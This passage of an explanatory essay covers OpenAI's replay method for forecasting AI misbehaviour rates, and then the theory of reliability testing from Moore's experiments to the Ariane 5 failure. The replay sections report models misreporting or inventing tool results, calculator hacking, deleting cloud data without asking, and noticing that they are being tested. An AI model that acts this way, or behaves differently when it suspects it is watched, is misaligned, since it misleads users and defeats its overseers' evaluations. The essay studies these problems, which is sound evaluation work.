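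|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Rates are per 100,000 replies.*

Replay correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple. Its advantage there over using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast was almost exactly offset by its disadvantage on invented facts, where GPT-5.2's rate was much closer to the actual result. Most of replay's remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

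In the 11 categories where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay's prediction was more accurate than assuming GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same in eight. Among the nine categories with smaller changes, it was more accurate in only three. Replay's advantage on large changes is useful, because a company that assumes nothing will change gets no warning. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so the company can't use replay only for those. It has to decide whether a predicted jump is real or an error in the software, and an occasional error of 21 makes that difficult.

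### Transcripts that don't look like tests

Because replay uses real messages, it leaves out most of the cues that reveal an invented test. To check this, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from production, replay and ordinary evaluations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as a test or real use. The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for statements that its conduct was being tested and for mentions of how its answer would be graded or monitored.

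| Transcripts | Classified as tests | Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

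The detector's figures for two further evaluations, OpenAI's private tests of question-answering and programming, were 98.89 and 99.51 per cent. Its reasoning suggests it relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

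Expressed suspicion was about as rare in replayed chats as in real ones, so by the previous section's formula it can hardly have affected the forecasts. But the detector was run on each transcript separately, and it might have picked up small differences if given a real reply and a replayed one side by side. The researchers made that harder comparison for programming agents, where replay is much more difficult.

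### Tools that depend on the outside world

A chat model can often answer from the conversation alone. A programming agent has to open files, run commands and contact other computers, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. By the time testers replay the task, somebody has edited the files and the other computers return different results. Spirit's stored files posed the same problem, but here much of the missing state is on machines that belong to other people.

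Giving the new model access to the live systems would not solve the problem. The model might delete data or leak a password during the test, and those are the accidents the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. They gave it four kinds of help:

- **The original session.** If the agent repeats an earlier command, the simulator can return the same result, including failures such as a lost connection. This matters because unexpected failures often provoke misbehaviour. The record helps less when the new model takes a different path.
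- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on an isolated copy and report what actually happens.
- **Commands and results from other sessions.** These show what a tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change them.

The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 as a programming agent. GPT-5.5 replayed the last part of each session. A judge built on GPT-5.4 then saw the shared beginning with the real and replayed endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the replay 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

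This is a good result, particularly because the researchers kept improving the judge as well as the simulator. But it covers only one judge, GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might detect something it missed. A convincing simulation can also be wrong. If the simulator reports that a backup exists when the real backup had failed, the transcript may look ordinary, but the agent may then delete files it would otherwise have kept.

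Having a model replay its own sessions is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own programming sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of those in the real sessions, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.5 had no real sessions before its release, so OpenAI could not make the same comparison then, but it predicted from replay that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

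### Later models

OpenAI has not always completed the final step of checking its forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI warned that its users' conversations and its own processing change over time. By the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, it had changed the replay software so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. OpenAI admits this in the GPT-5.6 system card and says it will prioritize the comparison in future.

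The card includes another same-model replay, in which GPT-5.5 replayed its own chats. A company can't run this kind of test on a model before releasing it, but it can run one on the model it is about to replace to find out how accurate its software is. The median environment error was 1.5. Chance could explain some of the errors but not several others, so the changes to the software had not removed the problem.

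OpenAI also used these results to correct for the software's errors. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol's replay with GPT-5.5's replay rather than with GPT-5.5's production rate. Suppose the software misses half of all lies, and the true rates are 40 for the old model and 20 for the new one. Replay then gives 20 and 10. Both figures are too low, but they correctly show that the rate will halve. This works only if the software affects both models equally. If the new model uses a tool more often, and the replay handles that tool badly, the comparison will be wrong.

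For programming agents, replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast slightly easier than one based only on sessions from the previous model.

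OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of 54,218 programming tasks. Graders flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's sessions for seriously unwanted actions, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, chose GPT-6 Astra's replay as the real session 42.6 per cent of the time.

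GPT-6 Astra's stated suspicion that it was being tested is unlikely to explain its whole improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Astra had behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, but would otherwise have misbehaved in those tasks as often as in the others, its true rate would be about 0.069 per cent instead of the measured 0.063, compared with 0.135 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. The 0.069 per cent estimate can't account for suspicion that the model didn't write down, or for a tendency to become suspicious specifically in tasks where it would have done harm.

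### New uses and rare failures

Old conversations can show how a new model handles what people already do, but they contain little about the new uses it will make possible. If a company gives its model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, no recording includes a request to pay a bill. News and the seasons also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues caution that their results, from one series of similar models, don't show that replay would still work after a large change of this kind.

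Replay also misses most very rare failures, because they are unlikely to turn up in the sample. A later section gives the bounds. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A company could oversample risky conversations and correct for this afterwards. If a risky kind makes up 1 per cent of real use and 50 per cent of the sample, each failure found there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The testers would still have to know which conversations are risky.

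### Replaying public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations. To find out whether outsiders could do something similar, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This gives an outsider some useful information, but it is too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

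Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, an increase that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more models and found that hiding the reasoning mattered most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This is to be expected, because a grader who can't see the reasoning can hardly tell that the model had doubts to hide.

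Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat conversations, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models in both sets of results, the ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, the tool for simulated tests that the UK AI Security Institute adapted. The agreement is hard to interpret because Petri's scenarios concern serious deception and sabotage, while WildChat is mostly short, everyday requests. Both methods may be measuring the models' general quality. The judge may also have favoured other OpenAI models, although using a different OpenAI model as judge hardly changed the order.

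Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking and false claims of finished work. By one measure, the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting.

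## How much a run of matching tests can prove

OpenAI's replays test a new model on a sample of real user requests. If a test of this or any other kind finds no failures, it can prove that a machine will always behave correctly, provided the machine is small enough and the tests are well chosen. For most systems, it gives only an upper limit on how often they fail, and that limit applies only to situations like those tested.

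### Moore's experiments

Edward Moore published some of the first exact results in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. He imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and record its outputs but can't open it. The machine has a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the next input determine the output and the next state, as described by *f* and *g* in the opening section.

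Moore proved that no set of tests can identify such a machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. Some other machine will always give the same results on those tests and a different result on another. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has *N* inputs, a second machine can behave like the first for *N* inputs and differently afterwards. The pump controller that failed after 1,000 hours is a practical example.

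Another of Moore's theorems, which the online text *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, concerns an experimenter who knows exactly how a machine works but not which state it is in. For some machines, no experiment can reveal the starting state. Imagine a box with two buttons, a lamp and three states:

| Starting state | Red button | Green button |
|---|---|---|
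| A | Lamp stays off | Lamp flashes |
| B | Lamp stays off | Lamp stays off |
| C | Lamp flashes | Lamp stays off |

Every press also puts the box in state A. If the box starts in B, the lamp stays off whichever button the experimenter presses first. The experimenter then knows only that the box started in A or B if the button was red, or in B or C if it was green. Further presses don't reveal which, because the box is now in A.

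With two boxes in the same unknown state, the experimenter could press red on one and green on the other and identify B immediately. Copying a deployed system's stored state is therefore worthwhile even when engineers know the program perfectly. They can run several experiments on copies of the state, whereas the first experiment on the original would destroy it.

### A finite test set that proves equivalence

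If the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, a finite set of tests can prove two machines equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, however long. M. P. Vasilevskii showed this in 1973, and Tsun Chow showed it independently in 1978.

The proof in Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, requires the following:

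- The experimenter knows how one of the machines works. It has *n* states, and no two of them are equivalent.
- The other machine has at most *m* states, where *m* is at least *n*.
- Both machines accept the same inputs and respond to every input in every state.
- Each machine's output and next state depend only on its current state and the input.
- Every test begins in a fixed initial state, from which each machine can reach all its other states.

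The experimenter builds the tests from the known machine:

1. Find input sequences that lead to each state, and extend each one by every possible input.
2. Find a set of sequences, *W*, that distinguishes the states. For any two states, at least one sequence in *W* must produce different outputs.
3. Follow each sequence from step 1 with each sequence in *W*.
4. If *m* is larger than *n*, also insert every possible sequence of up to *m* − *n* inputs between the two parts.

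A turnstile, which Vaandrager and Melse also use as an example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it. A push then lets one person through, and in this version the turnstile locks again. One push is enough to distinguish the states, so *W* contains only a push. If the turnstile under test has at most two states, the method needs three tests:

| Inputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
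| Push, push | Locked, locked |
| Coin, coin, push | Nothing, nothing, free |
| Coin, push, push | Nothing, free, locked |

A two-state turnstile that passes these three tests will behave correctly for any sequence of coins and pushes. A turnstile with a third state that records a second coin would also pass them, but after two coins it would let two people through instead of one. If the experimenter allows for three states, the method gives six tests, and one of them, "coin, coin, push, push", reveals the difference.

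### How the test set grows

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a formula for this growth. If *i* is the number of possible inputs and *e* = *m* − *n* is the number of extra states, the number of tests grows at most in proportion to *n*² × *i*^(*e*+1). Allowing for one more state therefore multiplies the limit by *i*.

Moore's example of a combination lock shows why cleverer tests can't avoid this growth in general. A lock with a six-digit code needs only about seven states to track how many correct digits it has received, but someone who doesn't know the code may have to try a million combinations, since a wrong one gives no clue to the right one.

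The pump controller has 2^20 possible inputs and 1,024 stored states. One unknown extra bit of stored state could add another 1,024 states. If the engineers allow for that bit, the formula's limit grows by a factor of 2^20,480, a number with more than 6,000 digits.

Chow tried the method by hand on three real designs. A graphics program with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests. One part of a process-control system, with five states and four inputs, needed 48 tests, and they found a subtle error that two common kinds of test could have missed. A telephone design with 23 states was too large, so he split it up and simplified the larger part to 11 states and five inputs. Each time, he assumed that the correct version had as many states as the design he was checking. He calls that number an estimate that depends on human judgment.

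For larger systems, such an estimate is hard to make and often useless. Peleska (2008) points out that hardware always has a finite number of states, but too many for equivalence testing based on that number to be practical. Vaandrager and Melse therefore drop the limit and assume instead that every state of the machine lies within a few inputs of a state that testers know how to reach. They prove that two established methods already find every fault in such machines, even those with a great many extra states. This improves testing for faults close to normal operation, but the pump controller's fault is 1,000 hourly steps from the state in which its tests began.

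Engineers can often confirm that a deployed system runs the same program as its twin, so the number of states may not be the main difficulty. Other conditions of the theorem are harder to meet. Spirit could not return to a testbed's clean initial state before each test. Remote Agent's deadlock depended on when the processor switched tasks, which a model checker controls as an input but ordinary tests did not. On a busy language-model server, one user's answer can depend on other users' requests. The theorem applies to such systems only if engineers include these influences in the machine they describe, which makes that machine far larger.

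### No failures in *n* trials

Statistical testing can give a weaker guarantee without assuming a limit on the number of states. The trials must be independent and chosen at random from the mix of situations the system meets in use.

If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the bound is 0.1 per cent. A system that failed more often than that would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000.

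For a system that runs continuously, hours can replace trials in the calculation. Deep Space 1's engineers ran Remote Agent for about 300 hours on a realistic testbed without the deadlock, so the upper bound is 3/300, or 0.01 deadlocks an hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one deadlock in 20 hours is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent. The tests therefore could not rule out a deadlock on the first day, even if conditions in flight and on the testbed had been identical. To reduce the figure to 1 per cent, the team would have needed about 6,000 hours without a deadlock, or 250 days of continuous running on one testbed. Even this calculation overstates the evidence from the tests, because the team kept changing the program while testing it.

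The 18 per cent is an upper bound, and the most likely figure may be much lower. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate the chance of future failure directly, assuming no prior knowledge of the system. If the system has run for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 300 hours, that gives a 94 per cent chance of surviving the next 20 hours and an even chance of surviving the next 300.

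Both calculations treat the testbed and the spacecraft as equivalent, and this assumption greatly affects the estimated risk of a second deadlock in the final six-hour run. The ground and flight records together contain one deadlock in about 320 hours, which gives a 2 per cent chance of another. The flight record alone gives 26 per cent, although one event is too few for a precise estimate.

If a tester runs a deterministic program 3,000 times from the same stored state with the same inputs, the runs count as one trial. Three thousand answers from a language model to one prompt give a bound only for that prompt.

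Replay comes closer to meeting the requirement, since OpenAI chooses its conversations at random from real ones. But if a kind of failure occurs once in a million replies, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Even if the sample contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day could still send up to 3,000 bad ones.

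### Situations outside the tests

The 3/*n* rule fails if the tests leave out some of the situations that occur in use. Let *q* be the share of real use that falls outside the tests, and let *b* be the upper bound on the failure rate inside them. The tests contain no evidence about the outside share, so the worst case is that the system fails there every time. The overall bound is then:

(1 − *q*)*b* + *q*

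With 3,000 successful tests, *b* is 0.1 per cent. If 1 per cent of real use lies outside the tests, the overall bound is 0.99 × 0.1 + 1, or about 1.1 per cent. The table shows how the overall bound changes as the number of tests increases.

| Tests without a failure | Bound inside the tests | Overall bound if *q* = 1% | Overall bound if *q* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.99% | 1.10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
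| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

More tests of the same kind cannot bring the third column below 1 per cent. A team that has run 3,000 tests gains far more by extending them to nine-tenths of the situations they miss than by repeating them a thousand times.

The pump controller is an extreme case. If it runs for a year without a break, its count is at 1,000 or more for 89 per cent of the year. A million tests on a fresh twin cover none of that time, so the overall bound is at least 89 per cent.

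No sensible engineer expects a system to fail in every untested situation, and an engineer with independent evidence can use a lower failure rate for those situations. If reading the program shows that at most one untested situation in ten could cause a failure, the last term becomes 0.1 × *q*. This evidence has to come from outside the matching tests. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to any assumption behind a safety claim. A cautious engineer estimates how likely the assumption is to be false and counts every such case as a failure.

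An engineer can estimate *q* from records of real use. If the tests cover all of 3,000 situations chosen at random from the deployed system's logs, the 95 per cent upper bound on *q* is 0.1 per cent. (Two separate 95 per cent bounds hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.) Deciding whether the tests cover a situation is difficult, and engineers can recognise an untested one from a log only if the log records the details that matter. On the eighteenth day, Spirit's activities would have looked familiar to anyone comparing lists of commands, because the difference was in how many directory entries the rover had accumulated.

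The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that any claim of dependability be explicit, because no system can be dependable under all conditions. For tests on an identical copy, this means stating which situations the tests represent as well as how many tests the system passed.

### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators of civil aircraft require some equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one copy.

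Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), start from a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and consider several ways to shorten the wait. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Running tests faster than real time can help with a system that makes one decision a day, but a flight-control computer makes at least ten a second and already uses much of its processor's speed, so there is little room to speed up its tests.

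Another approach is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and repair faults. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs, optimistically assuming that each repair would keep reducing the failure rate by the same proportion. They calculated that the last fault that had to be repaired would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years to appear. Real programs may be worse. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

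Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million inputs and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. To show that such joint failures are rare enough, engineers would need to do as much testing as they were trying to avoid.

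Software may still be that reliable. The Bell telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year. But engineers knew this from the records of many switches in service, and no such records exist when a new type of aircraft first carries passengers.

### Replies to the 1993 papers

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe two opposing responses to their argument. Some engineers entirely reject assigning failure probabilities to design faults, and think that demanding them wastes resources and encourages self-deception. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and conclude that aviation authorities are right to certify software on evidence of good development practices, without a numerical failure rate.

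Littlewood and Strigini reply that both groups still have to decide which practices make accidents rare enough, and that this is a question about probability. Their answer is convincing as far as it goes. Good practice may well produce reliable software, but a certificate that records only the practice doesn't show how reliable the software is. They add that the profession has collected little evidence of how well its recommended practices work, or how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

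They also correct the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers, for example, now allow much longer simulated tests. But as the number of tests grows and *b* shrinks, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct. More tests don't reduce that doubt, which is *q* in the notation above.

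Standards have not resolved the conflict. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Requirements have also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini compare the protection systems of two British nuclear power stations. The limit for Sizewell B's was one failure in ten million demands, and the limit for a later proposed design was one in a billion. By the 3/*n* rule, the number of successful trials needed rises from 30 million to three billion.

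Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examine what an expert can safely claim when unsure of their own judgment. The untested-share formula also applies here. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. If the expert is wrong, the system could at worst fail on every demand, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be slightly over 1 per cent. Almost all of that chance comes from the expert's 1 per cent of doubt.

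An alternative is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s barred engineers from assuming a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, and a separate protection system could provide the rest of the required reliability. About 30,000 successful trials would be enough to support the one-in-10,000 rate.

Autonomous vehicles have to meet a less extreme target. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show that it does no worse, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars could do this by driving 300,000 miles each, which is feasible, though any major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles. The miles also have to come from the places and weather in which the cars will operate. If a company tests in sunny cities and then expands to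 snowy ones, driving in snow falls under *q*.

Adding up the miles this way works because the cars encounter different situations. Two identical computers given the same inputs provide hardly more evidence about their software than one does.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket carried a pair of such computers on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Each was part of an inertial reference unit, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software. One guided the rocket, and the other was ready to take over if the first failed. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket was lost.

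The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4:

1. A program for aligning the units before launch continued to run for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 5 it had no use by then.
2. The program converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767.
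3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large to convert.
4. The backup unit's computer detected the error and shut down, as its specification required.
5. The active unit's computer did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
6. The main computer interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data, and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

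The rocket turned sharply and began to break up. Its designers had chosen the shutdown rule for random hardware faults, when it makes sense to stop the failed unit and use the other. Switching units doesn't help with a software fault, because both copies contain it and receive the conditions that trigger it. If each unit had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a hardware failure on each flight, both would fail on about one flight in a million. If the software had the same chance of receiving a value it couldn't handle, both would fail on one flight in a thousand.

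The engineers had analysed the risk of failed conversions and identified seven vulnerable variables. They protected only four, partly because they wanted to use at most 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The velocity value did stay within its limit on Ariane 4, so that rocket's successful flights were good evidence about Ariane 4, but they were no evidence about whether this fault would occur on Ariane 5, because none of them had covered Ariane 5's trajectory.

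The units had passed rigorous tests as individual pieces of equipment, but nobody had tested them with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. Engineers also simulated the complete flight many times. They had originally planned to connect the real units for these simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because the test signals could not be precise enough and partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board accepts that these reasons were technically valid, but concludes that less precise simulations with the real units would have been better.

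Even with the trajectory added, a test that only compared one unit with the other would have shown a match, because both would have received the same signals, produced the same measurements and shut down at almost the same moment. To recognise a failure, the engineers also needed an independent standard of correct behaviour, such as the simulated rocket's orientation at each moment. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software in a simulation using the actual flight's trajectory and reproduced the shutdown.
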